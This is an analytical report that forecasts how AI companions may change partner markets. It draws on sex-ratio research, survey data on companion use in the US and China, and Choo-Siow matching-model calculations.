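# Forecasting the social effects of AI companions from research on imbalanced partner markets

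## What partner markets are and why they bear on AI companions

A partner market is all the people in a place who are looking for a partner, seen as two sides choosing each other. Economists often call it the marriage market and biologists the mating market. The word "market" refers to competition, whether or not money changes hands: people on each side want the best partner who will have them, and what they can expect depends on how many others are looking. In many times and places, one sex has outnumbered the other among the people looking. Social scientists have studied the consequences for more than a century, almost always for men and women seeking each other.

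An AI companion is a chatbot or AI character that a person uses for an ongoing romantic, sexual or emotional relationship, whether or not its developer built it for that. Companions may affect partner markets by leading some users to withdraw, meaning they stop looking for a human partner or look less. Withdrawal changes the chances of finding a partner for everyone still looking, including people who have never used a companion.

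### Two ways to count men and women

The adult sex ratio is the number of adult men per 100 adult women in a population. The operational sex ratio is the number of men looking for a partner per 100 women looking for one. *Adult sex ratios* (Schacht, Beissinger and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on animals and humans, warns that scholars often confuse the two. The adult sex ratio is rarely exactly 100. About 51 per cent of newborns are boys, but men die at higher rates than women at every age, so women outnumber men later in life. Migration can also raise or lower the ratio in a particular town or country.

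A town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women has an adult sex ratio of 100 men per 100 women. Suppose 600 couples have formed and are not looking, which leaves 400 single men and 400 single women. If 300 of those men and 200 of those women want a partner, the operational sex ratio, which counts only people who are looking, is 150. Single people who took up an AI companion and stopped looking could change the operational ratio without changing the adult one.

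| Who stops looking | Men looking | Women looking | Operational sex ratio | Adult sex ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 50 men | 250 | 200 | 125 | 100 |
| 50 women | 300 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| 50 men and 50 women | 250 | 150 | 167 | 100 |

If 50 people in this town stop looking for a partner, the ratio of men to women changes more when they are women, because fewer women are looking. If 50 men and 50 women stop looking, the imbalance still gets worse, because 50 is a larger share of the women looking than of the men.

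The adult sex ratio stays at 100 throughout, which makes forecasting difficult because most studies of modern human populations use that ratio. Hagen and Scelza, who reviewed how sex ratios and social norms interact, give a good reason for using it. Bargaining between men and women partly determines who spends time in the market, so the operational ratio is a poor measure of what drives that bargaining. Schacht and colleagues add that nobody yet understands well how the effects of the two ratios differ, and that adults who are not currently seeking a mate still influence the choices of those who are. Evidence from wars may overstate the effect of the same number of men withdrawing into chatbots, because those men can return to the market and men who died cannot.

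### Becker, Guttentag and Secord

Researchers observed the effects of imbalanced partner markets before there was a theory of them. In the 19th century, W. E. B. Du Bois studied African Americans in Philadelphia and linked a shortage of men to lower marriage rates and higher separation rates. Early in the 20th century, Groves and Ogburn argued that couples form according to the principles of an economic market.

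The economist Gary Becker worked the comparison out formally in 1973. In the version that Becker published as *A Theory of Marriage* (1974), the analysis starts from two assumptions: people marry when they expect to be better off than they would be single, and they compete with one another for mates. Becker pictured each household as producing a bundle of goods that nobody can trade with other households, among them meals, children, recreation, companionship, love and health. Call the size of the bundle Z. A man and a woman have reason to marry only if

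Z (together) ≥ Z (man alone) + Z (woman alone).

If a man and a woman could each produce 10 units alone and 26 together, marriage would yield a gain of 6. Neither would accept less than 10. How they split the other 6 depends on the supply of and demand for mates, and Becker named the sex ratio as one of the factors that determine the split.

In Becker's account, people gain from marrying because neither their own time nor anything firms sell fully replaces a partner's time. Becker conceded that people can pay for cleaning, food and sexual gratification, "but not own children". In this theory, an AI companion is a new service that replaces part of a partner's time, so it raises what a person can have alone. Unless couples benefit from it just as much, the gain from marrying shrinks, even for people who keep looking for a partner. The theory does not specify how closely AI companions substitute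 for a partner's time.

The psychologist Marcia Guttentag studied partner markets using history and population statistics. Epstein (2012) reports in *Sex and the Society* that Guttentag died in 1977 before finishing *Too Many Women?*, and that her husband, Paul Secord, completed the book, which was published in 1983. Guttentag found that marriages were stable and women tended to stay at home where men were in surplus, whereas marriages were unstable and women moved into paid work where women were in surplus. According to Kruger and Schlemmer, the book predicted that when men are scarce, women have little power and men treat them as sex objects, more households lack fathers, and women may become more interested in feminism as they try to change the balance.

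When women are scarce, they gain stable marriages but not much freedom, a result Becker's scheme alone would not predict. Guttentag and Secord explained it by separating power within a couple, which scarcity can give to either sex, from power over economic, legal and social life, which men have almost always held.

### Why the scarcer sex can set terms

Suppose 150 men and 100 women are looking for partners. A woman who turns down an offer or leaves a partner can expect another offer soon. A man in the same position may wait a long time, and at least 50 men will stay single unless the numbers change. Both sides know this, so men have reason to offer more and demand less. Economists use the term "outside option" for how good a person's life would be without their current or prospective partner. The better someone's outside option, the more bargaining power they have, meaning the more they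 can shape the terms of the relationship.

Biologists have tested parts of this logic by changing the number of males and females. In fruit flies and gobies, according to Schacht and colleagues, males court more but succeed less often when they are in surplus, and females take longer to choose. When females are in surplus, males have fewer rivals, but the average male can have more mates, and a few males may win most of them. Competition among males therefore does not simply rise with their number, contrary to what Darwin supposed in 1871.

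Hagen and Scelza point out that people of the more numerous sex can offer what the scarcer sex wants, such as more care for children, or use coercion to try to regain the power they lose by being more numerous. Gender norms also restrict whom men and women may choose and how freely, and scarcity gives a woman leverage only if she can refuse.

### What a companion can and cannot supply

AI companions now provide much of what people seek in a partner. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Six had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and most of the others used apps made for companionship or role-play. They described getting attention at any hour, constant encouragement, and a chance to talk about worries they did not want to burden friends with. One man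 texted his companion over breakfast and got back reminders to wear sunscreen. Another would briefly recount his day and then go straight to sexual conversation.

Companions of this kind supply talk, affection and sexual content, but not children, earnings, touch or a share of the housework. One woman ended her relationship with her companion because she valued physical time with a partner, and it could discuss a film with her only from what it found on the web. A second missed her companion whenever she travelled and saw something beautiful. She had also told it that she was pregnant, and the two role-played prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. Another participant's companion produced a message about the solid finances it could build for the couple if it had a physical body. In the last two cases, what Becker would have counted, a child or an income, existed only in conversation.

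Sixteen volunteers, recruited largely through online communities, can show what kinds of things a companion offers but not how many users value them. People also differ in how much they mind what a companion lacks. A companion can be a substitute for a human partner or a supplement, used alongside a partner or while looking for one. Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with conversational AI, disagreed about whether an AI could replace a partner. One of them got more companionship from the human and "a sense of love" from the AI. For people who want children, that should be the strongest reason to keep looking for a human partner.

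### Rob Brooks on artificial intimacy

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales who studies sexual conflict and reproduction, has done the most to connect such technology with competition for mates. *Artificial Intimacy* (Brooks, 2021) groups the technology into algorithmic matchmakers, digital lovers and virtual friends. It argues that friendship and love grow out of small, repeated exchanges in which people pay attention, act generously and tell each other about themselves. Software can take part in such exchanges and learn which of them keep a person coming back.

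In the slides of a later talk, also called *Artificial Intimacy*, Brooks describes intimacy as taking another person into one's sense of self, which people do by gradually disclosing more about themselves. Users can gradually disclose more to a chatbot in the same way. Brooks wrote in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts* that users have no separate instincts for machines, so they use the ones they have for people.

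That article drew on a 2024 paper by Brooks in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* about how AI might alter human evolution. If technology takes up time that some people would have spent with others, it can affect who has children. Over many generations, natural selection could then make the inherited traits that affect people's susceptibility to the technology rarer or more common. Brooks suggests that descendants might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary. He says this is speculation with a strong chance of being wrong. Even if he is right, the process would take too many generations to help forecast the next twenty years. *The Unexpected Benefits of Artificial Intimacy* (2023), Quillette's interview with Brooks, covers a nearer-term claim under the label "mating economics", that digital lovers may change who competes for human partners, perhaps for the better.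 A related and much disputed proposal, the male sedation hypothesis, holds that virtual substitutes make unpartnered men less likely to compete and to be violent.

Kucirkova objected in *Book Review* in 2021 that the book dwelt on physical gratification and neglected empathy, trust and belonging, and that people would need a long time to let such machines into their intimate lives. Events since then have counted against the second point. On the first, sex dolls may well be unable to supply a sense of being understood, as Kucirkova wrote, but Chen and Hiniker's participants said they got this from text on a phone. Companions therefore compete with human partners to provide something Kucirkova expected only humans to provide.

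### Why a forecast has to borrow its evidence

Nobody can yet measure the effect of companions from records of marriages, births or crime, because these outcomes take years to show, official statistics do not record who has a companion, and none of the relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had lasted more than two years. Demographers have barely begun to study the question. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) identifies four channels through which AI may alter births over the next two decades (jobs, reproductive medicine, dating algorithms, and the information that shapes people's ideals), but companions are not among them. The Institute for Family Studies' *What will artificial intelligence do to birthrates* asks whether companions will draw many young people out of the dating and marriage market and answers "Who knows?", though it still expects fewer births.

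Governments are regulating AI companions before data on their social effects are available. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 restrict emotionally manipulative companion services and forbid providers from aiming to replace social interaction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down services, as Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reported, and many Chinese people suspected that the government wanted more babies. In *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan similarly said that officials dislike attachments that could take people "out of the marriage market". This is an outsider's interpretation, and the rules themselves address dependence and the protection of minors.

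China also shows why it matters which sex withdraws. If surplus men withdrew, the partner market there would move closer to balance, but if women did, it would become more imbalanced. A New Statesman (2026) review of Muldoon's book *Love Machines* describes companions as appealing to young men in China, which has around 30 million more men than women. Fortune's report centres on a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged some 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend.

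Without direct evidence, forecasters can use natural experiments, in which researchers compare places where a war, law or migration changed the balance of men and women with places where it did not. These studies cover marriage and crime but not chatbots, and studies of companion users rarely cover marriage or crime. Connecting the two requires inference, which is weakest where withdrawing from the partner market differs from death or emigration, because people can withdraw partially and can reverse the decision.

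The forecast includes violence because men who cannot find a partner may compete more dangerously with one another or become violent toward women. Family formation covers how many people marry or live together, how many children they have and how long they stay together. Bargaining power affects how partners divide work and money, and who gets their way when they disagree. Wellbeing covers both the people who use companions and the people left without a partner when the market changes.

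## Who uses AI companions and who stops looking for a partner

AI companions change the operational sex ratio only if they change how many men or women are looking for a partner. Surveys have mostly covered the easier question of whether people use companions, and estimates for the United States range from about 2 per cent of online adults to about half of young people who already have a partner. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and the people surveyed, so a forecaster has to choose which figures to use.

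### Ever, this month or often

Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll, family researchers at Brigham Young University, found that 19 per cent of US adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The figure appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, a summary of their 2025 report on nearly 3,000 adults. Among people aged 18 to 30, 31 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women had done so, compared with 15 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women over 30. According to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, respondents were asked whether they had used such technology, so the figures don't distinguish people who tried it once from those who talk to a companion every night.

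The share is much smaller when people are asked about the past month. Gallup surveyed nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 for a study that Harvard Business Review published in January 2026. The fieldwork ended in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 10 per cent had used a chatbot as a romantic partner in the previous month, 23 per cent as a friend and 74 per cent for any purpose.

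Among adults of all ages, romantic use is rarer still. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defines a companion user as anyone who has used a system such as ChatGPT in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which include entertainment, advice and discussing feelings. By that definition, 27 per cent of online US adults were companion users in May 2026. Two-thirds of them had used AI for entertainment and only 9 per cent for romantic chat, or about 2.4 per cent of all online adults. The poll may have missed people who use only a dedicated companion app, because it started from users of general-purpose models. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that one in 10 used chatbots for emotional support and fewer for companionship.

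Young people who already have a partner report the highest rates of AI romantic companion use. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) found that 15 per cent of them often chatted with an AI romantic companion and another 34 per cent had at least tried it. Respondents rated their use on a four-point scale from "never" to "often", and the researchers could only infer from other surveys that "often" meant at least once a month.

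| Source of the figure | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | US adults | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% |
| Institute for Family Studies | US adults aged 18 to 30 | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | Men 31%, women 23% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered US adults aged 18 to 30 | Often chat with a romantic companion | 15% |
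| EMARKETER, on Gallup's survey | US adults aged 18 to 28 | Used a chatbot as a romantic partner in the past month | 10% |
| Elon University | Online US adults | Romantic chat in the past six months | About 2% |

Growth in use over time does not explain the differences between survey estimates. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* (2026) reported on a July 2026 poll of 2,000 online adults. Its figure was about half the 2025 figure for chatting with a simulated partner, even though the poll was later and flirting is a looser test.

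Differences between samples probably matter more. Careless answers inflate estimates of any rare behaviour. Suppose 5 per cent of people actually use a romantic companion each month and one respondent in 20 ticks boxes at random. Half of these careless respondents will tick "yes", and the survey's estimate will be just over 7 per cent. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks and screened for bots, which should reduce this error but not remove it. Embarrassment lowers estimates. In their survey, 69 per cent of regular users thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use, and some people who hide a companion from a partner will also hide it from a pollster.

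The share of people who recently used a companion romantically is a better starting point for a forecast than the share who have ever done so, because someone who tried it once and lost interest has little reason to stop dating. That suggests starting from roughly one in 10 Americans under 30, which is Gallup's figure, and a low single-digit percentage of adults overall.

### Men, women and age in the United States

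More American men than American women use companions, but the size of the gap depends on the kind of use. In the 2025 survey, young men were about 1.3 times as likely as young women to have chatted with a simulated partner and twice as likely to use one for sexual purposes (14 against 7 per cent). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 4 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women had used Character.ai, a service for talking to AI characters. The widest gap is in web traffic. Qian's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* reports on a scan of the 110 most popular companion platforms as of April 2025. The top 55 drew about seven men for every three women, and among visitors aged 18 to 24 the ratio was eight to two. Developers build most of these products for heterosexual men, so their traffic is weak evidence about women who talk to a boyfriend in ChatGPT.

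Unlike specialised companion apps, which more men than women use, ChatGPT is equally popular with both sexes. Pew Research Center found that 44 per cent of each used it, and that men's 11-point lead in overall chatbot use two years earlier had disappeared. Men were still more likely than women to use some other general-purpose assistants, including Gemini (29 against 20 per cent) and Grok (11 against 4). ChatGPT was the most common platform among the companion users Willoughby and colleagues surveyed. If romantic use moves from specialised apps to ChatGPT, the male lead may shrink. A forecaster who estimated the sex ratio of users from app traffic would then overstate how many more men than women might stop looking for a partner.

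Companion use in the broad sense is about as common at ages 30 to 49 as among younger adults. Elon University's poll counted 36 per cent of online adults aged 18 to 29 as companion users, 38 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, and 17 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. Romantic use is more common among younger adults, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that use for emotional support is also more common among under-30s than at older ages. The people most likely to take up a romantic companion are therefore at an age when many are still looking for a first long-term partner.

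### Companions alongside a human partner

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were all dating seriously, engaged or married, although people usually picture companion users as single. They recruited through Qualtrics, a company that runs online survey panels, and set quotas by sex, region and race to match the national population. Women made up 59 per cent of the final sample, against a quota of 52 per cent. Thirty-two per cent of respondents described themselves as bisexual or as mostly or completely homosexual, so the results only partly apply to a market of men and women seeking each other.

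Nearly 18 per cent of the men often chatted with a romantic companion, about five points more than the women. For romantic or sexual role-play, the figures were 15 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the gap in app traffic. Just over 17 per cent of married respondents chatted often, a higher share than among dating respondents.

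The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that partnered people may be as likely as single people to use AI companions, or more so. The evidence for this is thin. It is mainly that 15 per cent in the institute's survey chat often, compared with 10 per cent in Gallup's, and the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. The institute's survey does show that many users are not in the partner market, at least for now.

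Among respondents who used companions, 54 per cent said that companions replaced specific human relationships in their lives, but this is not a clear measure of withdrawal. The survey admitted only people who had a human partner, and the relationship replaced could have been with a friend or a former partner. The figure also combines the answers "sometimes" and "often", and only 21 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women chose "often". In addition, 68 per cent of users believed that companions enhanced their real-life relationships, so at least a fifth of users must have reported both effects.

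Willoughby and colleagues then compared relationship quality between two groups. The first was the 9 per cent of respondents (around 220 people) who often chatted and often role-played. The second was everyone else, including people who used companions occasionally. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Predicted chance of reporting | Heavy companion users | Everyone else |
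|---|---|---|
| A highly stable relationship | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| High satisfaction | 57% | 49% |

The researchers describe the first row as a 46 per cent lower likelihood of a stable relationship. That figure is the fall in the odds, which are the chance of having a stable relationship divided by the chance of not having one. Before rounding, the two chances are 42.4 and 28.2 per cent, so the odds fall from 0.74 to 0.39. The chance itself falls by 14 percentage points, or a third.

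Heavy users reported higher satisfaction but lower stability. When the team analysed the satisfaction questions separately, the gain appeared only for physical intimacy. Heavy users also reported more pornography use, more masturbation and slightly more sex with their human partner. The researchers propose that a companion gives people a "fragile satisfaction" by letting them avoid difficult conversations. A simpler possibility is that people with a strong interest in sex are more likely to use companions, have more sex and think about other partners. Under either explanation, heavy users had not substituted sex with a chatbot for sex with their partner.

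Willoughby and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their cross-sectional data cannot show whether people in unstable relationships turn to companions or companions make relationships less stable. They acknowledge that both are possible. Yet their summary refers to an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce, although they measured stability with a three-question scale and followed no couples over time. Even if companions do cause break-ups, a break-up returns both people to the partner market. The user withdraws from that market only if they then stay single because of the companion.

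Several percentages also differ between the summary and the body of *Secret Soulmates*. The share of regular users who found it easier to talk to the companion about their feelings than to real people is 68 per cent in the summary and 88 per cent in the body. The share who wished their partner behaved more like the AI is 50 per cent in the summary and 60 per cent in the body, and the share who wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI is 56 per cent in the summary and 68 per cent in the body. In the body, 53 per cent of women and 63 per cent of men wished their partner behaved more like the AI. The summary's overall figure of 50 per cent is lower than both, so the summary must describe a different group of users or contain a mistake.

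One publisher, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, works to strengthen family and religion, and the other, the Institute for Family Studies, works to strengthen marriage. The researchers call AI romance "counterfeit" and caution against using the word "relationship" for it. They also describe their 2025 result for people in their twenties as regular engagement, though the question covered anyone who had ever chatted with a simulated partner. These views don't make the counts wrong, and the researchers did report the satisfaction result even though it fits poorly with their argument, but they are a reason to rely on the tables more than on the commentary.

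### Virtual partners and the wish to marry

A study of Chinese users comes closer to measuring withdrawal because it asked participants whether they intended to marry. Jia-Lin Zhao and four colleagues published it in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* in 2025, and Dolan (2025) described its method and results in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* Between December 2023 and February 2024, Zhao's team surveyed 182 men and 321 women who had had a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. The team started with players of romance games such as *Light and Night* and *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice* and asked participants to pass the survey on (snowball sampling).

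Zhao's team tested which feelings about a virtual partner linked the time people spent with it to their intention to marry a real person. People who spent more time with the virtual partner felt closer to it and found the relationship more authentic, and people with those feelings were less inclined to marry. People who wished the character were real were also less inclined to marry. But people who spent more time with the virtual partner also felt more enjoyment and competence, and people with those feelings had more favourable attitudes to marriage and more confidence that they could achieve it.

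Participants who were more immersed in a virtual romance were more likely to endorse traditional norms about marriage, perhaps because the games tell conventional love stories. The team had expected immersion to loosen people's attachment to social norms.

Several of these links were stronger among men. Closeness to the virtual partner went with a larger drop in men's interest in marriage than in women's, which fits a forecast that men will withdraw first. But competence went with a greater wish to marry, and that link was also stronger among men. Because the two links point in opposite directions, the sex difference alone does not show whether men would leave the market in greater numbers.

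The study has the same weakness as *Secret Soulmates*, since people with little interest in marriage may simply be more drawn to virtual partners. It also used snowball sampling to recruit fans of romance games, so it cannot show how common these patterns are. Many of the virtual partners were game characters with written storylines, which cannot respond as freely as current chatbots. If closeness to a virtual partner lowers the wish to marry, chatbots may have a larger effect than these games did, though nobody has tested that.

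Interviews suggest that reluctance to find a partner often comes before playing romance games. Dong (2023), in *Emotional Utopia or Distortion in Spouse Selection*, interviewed ten players of these games, aged 15 to 25, for 15 minutes each. Most said the games had not changed their view of marriage. Over half disliked or feared men to some degree, and Dong concluded that these feelings predated the games, which then reinforced them. Ten players recruited through social networks are weak evidence, but a forecaster could easily blame the games for a player's lack of interest in marriage when she would have had none without them.

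### Young women in Chinese cities

Most accounts of AI companion users in China describe young urban women, although forecasts often assume that lonely men will be the ones who stop looking for a partner. Caixin Global's *China's AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) reported that China's companion apps mainly attract women aged 16 to 25. Qian found that leading Chinese platforms feature male characters and that many product managers design for women aged 25 to 35.

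The New York Times interviewed two such users for *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (The Star, 2026). Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old student, spends at least an hour a day talking to two AI boyfriends and has never been on a date with a person. Mercury Lu, who is 24 and works for a gaming company in Shanghai, said she had no time or energy to date.

Two explanations for the difference between China and the United States matter most for a forecast. The first is the local partner market. I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* notes that women considerably outnumber men among highly educated single people in Chinese cities, and that people tend to pair with others of similar status, which leaves many of these women with few potential partners. Qian adds that millions of unmarried men live in the countryside, where they have less exposure to AI and usually want a wife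 and children.

The second explanation is regulation. China bans pornography and heavily censors sexual content, so developers cannot easily sell the sexualised AI girlfriends that attract men elsewhere, and have built romance stories for women instead. To the extent that this explains the pattern, the sex ratio of Chinese users reflects what companies are allowed to sell as well as what people want. It could change if the rules changed or if men found what they wanted in a general-purpose chatbot.

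The evidence for the often repeated claim that Chinese users of AI companions are mostly women is fairly weak. Qian concedes that comprehensive data on users are limited, and relies largely on market analysts and on which customers companies target. In The Irish Times' *Is this the way the world ends?*, Qian also warned that some women may post about AI boyfriends to gain followers, while others may hide how attached they are.

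By contrast, Sixth Tone's *China's Gen Z Embraces AI* reported that 45.6 per cent of men and 37.2 per cent of women who responded to a survey by the Chinese social platform Soul used AI for companionship every day. Companionship is broader than romance and Soul surveyed its own users, so women may still dominate romance apps while men are at least as likely to use AI for company.

App data are also becoming a less reliable guide to who uses AI companions. By the time of The Star's article, monthly downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang, two leading Chinese companion apps, had fallen by about 95 per cent from their 2025 peak. Hong Shen of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies AI users in both countries, attributed part of the fall to people discovering they could have more personal conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools.

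If women are the main users, their withdrawal would worsen the national shortage of women but could reduce the imbalance in cities, where educated single women outnumber educated single men. If some of those women stopped looking for a partner, the ones who kept looking would have better prospects. Unmarried men in the countryside would lose out only if those women would otherwise have married them, which Qian's account of how far apart the two groups live makes doubtful for many. Forecasters therefore need the sex of users by city, age and education, because a national total could suggest that the imbalance is growing in a local market where it is shrinking.

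### From use to withdrawal

People who use AI companions have not necessarily stopped looking for a partner. Some already have one, some keep dating while they use a companion, and some never intended to look. Zhang told the New York Times that she wondered how she was supposed to date in real life in the future. She may belong to the last group, or she may be the kind of person a forecast should count, but nobody can observe whether she would have started dating without her AI boyfriends.

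Surveys offer only imperfect substitutes for the missing measurement. In the 2025 American survey, 21 per cent of those who had chatted with a simulated partner preferred AI communication to engaging with a real person, but this does not show whether they acted on that preference. In an Elon University survey, 11 per cent of companion users said they would rather talk to AI than to friends and family, but the question left out romantic partners. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, which used an earlier survey of 2,000 adults under 40, found that 7 per cent of those not married or cohabiting were open to a romantic partnership with an AI, though they could still be looking for a human partner.

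Match, an online dating company, surveyed single people, which is the right population for this question. The Week's *Are AI lovers replacing humans?* reported that 16 per cent of them, and a third of the youngest adult generation, had engaged with AI as a romantic companion. These figures show how many singles have tried an AI companion, but not how many then stopped dating.

Some evidence suggests that many users add a companion to a continuing human social life. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world in 2026. According to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33 per cent said they had an AI companion and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. However, the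 survey concerned friendship, and a person with close friends may still have given up on finding a partner.

To measure withdrawal, researchers would need to follow single people over time. They would ask at the start whether each person was looking for a partner and what that involved, such as sending messages or going on dates, and ask again after some had started using a companion. Comparing these users with similar singles who had not would help separate the companion's effect from a loss of interest that would have happened anyway. Randomly giving companions to half of a group of willing singles would separate the two better. Such studies would also need to record people who start looking more, since the sense of competence that Zhao's participants described could lead some users to start looking again.

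Until someone does this, a forecaster has to assume what share of users stop looking for a partner, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Take 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 28, of whom 100 use a romantic AI companion in a given month, and suppose that 60 of those were single and looking when they started. The partner market loses 3 people if one in 20 of them stops looking, and 30 if half of them do. No survey so far rules out either rate.

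## Working out how the partner market changes

After assuming how many users stop looking for a partner, a forecaster works out how many couples form, who stays single and on what terms people pair up. AI companions can change these outcomes in two ways. Some users stop looking, which shrinks one or both sides of the market. Others keep looking but can hold out for more because a companion makes being single better.

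Subtracting the people who withdraw gives the new operational sex ratio. It doesn't give the number of couples, or account for people who are still looking but have become harder to please. Economists have a rule that handles both problems.

### The Choo and Siow matching rule

Choo and Siow (2006), in *Who Marries Whom and Why*, turned Becker's theory into a formula that researchers can apply to census counts. In the model, each man compares marrying with staying single. His gain from marrying is the average gain for men, minus a transfer to his wife, plus a personal taste that differs from man to man. A woman makes the same comparison, except that she receives the transfer. Transfers include money, housework and giving way about where to live, and they can also go from wives to husbands.

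Choo and Siow assume that these personal tastes follow a distribution that keeps the algebra short. With one kind of man and one kind of woman, it leads to two equations, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

ln (couples ÷ single men) = men's gain − transfer

ln (couples ÷ single women) = women's gain + transfer

If more men than women want to marry on the current terms, men have to offer more, and the transfer rises until the two numbers agree. Researchers can rarely observe transfers, but adding the two equations removes them. Halving the sum and undoing the logarithm gives the rule:

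couples = G × √(single men × single women)

"Single men" and "single women" count the men and women who were looking and ended up without a partner. The square root of their product is the geometric mean, a kind of average. G is e (about 2.718) raised to the average of the men's gain and the women's gain. It rises when life in a couple improves and falls when life alone improves. Choo and Siow write one such equation for every pairing of types, such as 30-year-old men with 27-year-old women, so a change in one group affects the others.

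In a market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all looking for partners, let G be 2. The two sides are the same size, so they end up with equal numbers of singles, and there are two couples for every single man. The result is 667 couples, 333 single men and 333 single women. These inputs, like those in the three cases below, are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Decker, Lieb and colleagues (2010) proved in *Unique equilibria and substitution effects in a stochastic model* that the rule has exactly one solution for any G and any numbers of men and women. They also proved that adding men to the market raises the number of single men, lowers the number of single women and increases what those men transfer to their wives. When men withdraw, these effects reverse for those still looking.

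Forecasts based on the marriage rate of one sex can differ greatly depending on which sex is used. Choo and Siow estimated how many fewer US marriages there would have been in 1971 and 1972 if states that still restricted abortion had partly legalised it. Women's marriage rates implied 7,080 fewer marriages and men's implied 196,270. Choo and Siow's own rule, which gives the same number of marriages for both sexes, implied about 45,440 fewer, or 1.4 per cent of all marriages.

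The rule also separates a change in how many people are available from a change in how much they gain by marrying. Between 1970 and 1980, as the baby boomers grew up, the number of available men in Choo and Siow's data rose by 46 per cent and the number of available women by 39 per cent, but marriages rose by only 6.5 per cent. Choo and Siow found that the gain from marrying had dropped sharply for people aged 16 to 30. AI companions could change the number of people available by leading some to withdraw from the partner market, and could change the gain, G, by making single life better.

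### Case A: 100 men and 60 women withdraw

Suppose 10 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women stop looking for a partner because of an AI companion. Both assumed shares are high, since only about one in 10 young Americans had used a chatbot as a romantic partner in the past month, and many of those were not single. The men's share is larger because American men use companions more than women do.

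The market now has 900 men and 940 women, so the operational sex ratio falls from 100 to about 96. G is still 2, because nothing has changed for the people who remain. The rule gives 613 couples, which leaves 287 men and 327 women still looking. (The square root of 287 × 327 is about 306, and twice that is 613.) Including the 100 men who withdrew, 387 men have no partner, up from 333. The same number of women have no partner, because the two populations are equal in size and each couple has one man and one woman.

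The number of couples falls by 54, although 160 people withdrew. Of every three men who withdraw, two would have been in a couple, and another man takes one of those two places, so there is about one fewer couple for every three withdrawals. The fall is almost proportional to the number of withdrawals, so if only 10 men and 6 women withdrew, there would be about 5 fewer couples.

The terms of marriage shift slightly in favour of the men who are still looking. *How does the marriage market clear* (Siow, 2008) showed that the wife's share of the benefits of marriage rises with the ratio of single men to single women, and called the logarithm of this ratio "marriage market tightness". Here the ratio falls from 1 to 0.88, which lowers the transfer to wives by 0.065 units. The model measures transfers on the same scale as personal tastes, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28 units, so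 the change is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The share of men looking who find a partner rises from 66.7 to 68.1 per cent, and the share of women who do falls to 65.2 per cent.

### Cases B and C: single life improves

In case B nobody withdraws, but companions make single life better for men by 0.2 units. The men's gain from being in a couple falls by 0.2 and the women's stays the same, so the average falls by 0.1 and G drops from 2 to 1.81. The rule gives 644 couples, leaving 356 men and 356 women single.

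On average, men gain 0.13 units from this and women lose 0.07. Even women who have never used a companion lose. Because men now give up more when they marry, the transfer to wives falls by 0.1, which is half of the improvement in men's single lives.

A forecaster who followed only sex ratios would wrongly conclude that bargaining power had not changed. The operational sex ratio is still 100, meaning there are as many single men as single women. Siow's measure of tightness doesn't change either, because it tracks the terms of marriage only while the value of being single or married stays fixed.

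In case C, single life improves by 0.2 units for both sexes. G falls to 1.64 and the number of couples to 621, a bigger drop than in case B, but terms don't change, and men and women are both better off by 0.07 units. This measure takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, so it doesn't account for someone who prefers a companion now and regrets it at 45.

| | Men looking | Women looking | Couples | Men without a partner | Women without a partner | Average change for men looking | Average change for women looking |
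|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 333 | 333 | | |
| A: 100 men and 60 women withdraw | 900 | 940 | 613 | 387 | 387 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| B: single life improves for men | 1,000 | 1,000 | 644 | 356 | 356 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| C: single life improves for both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 621 | 379 | 379 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

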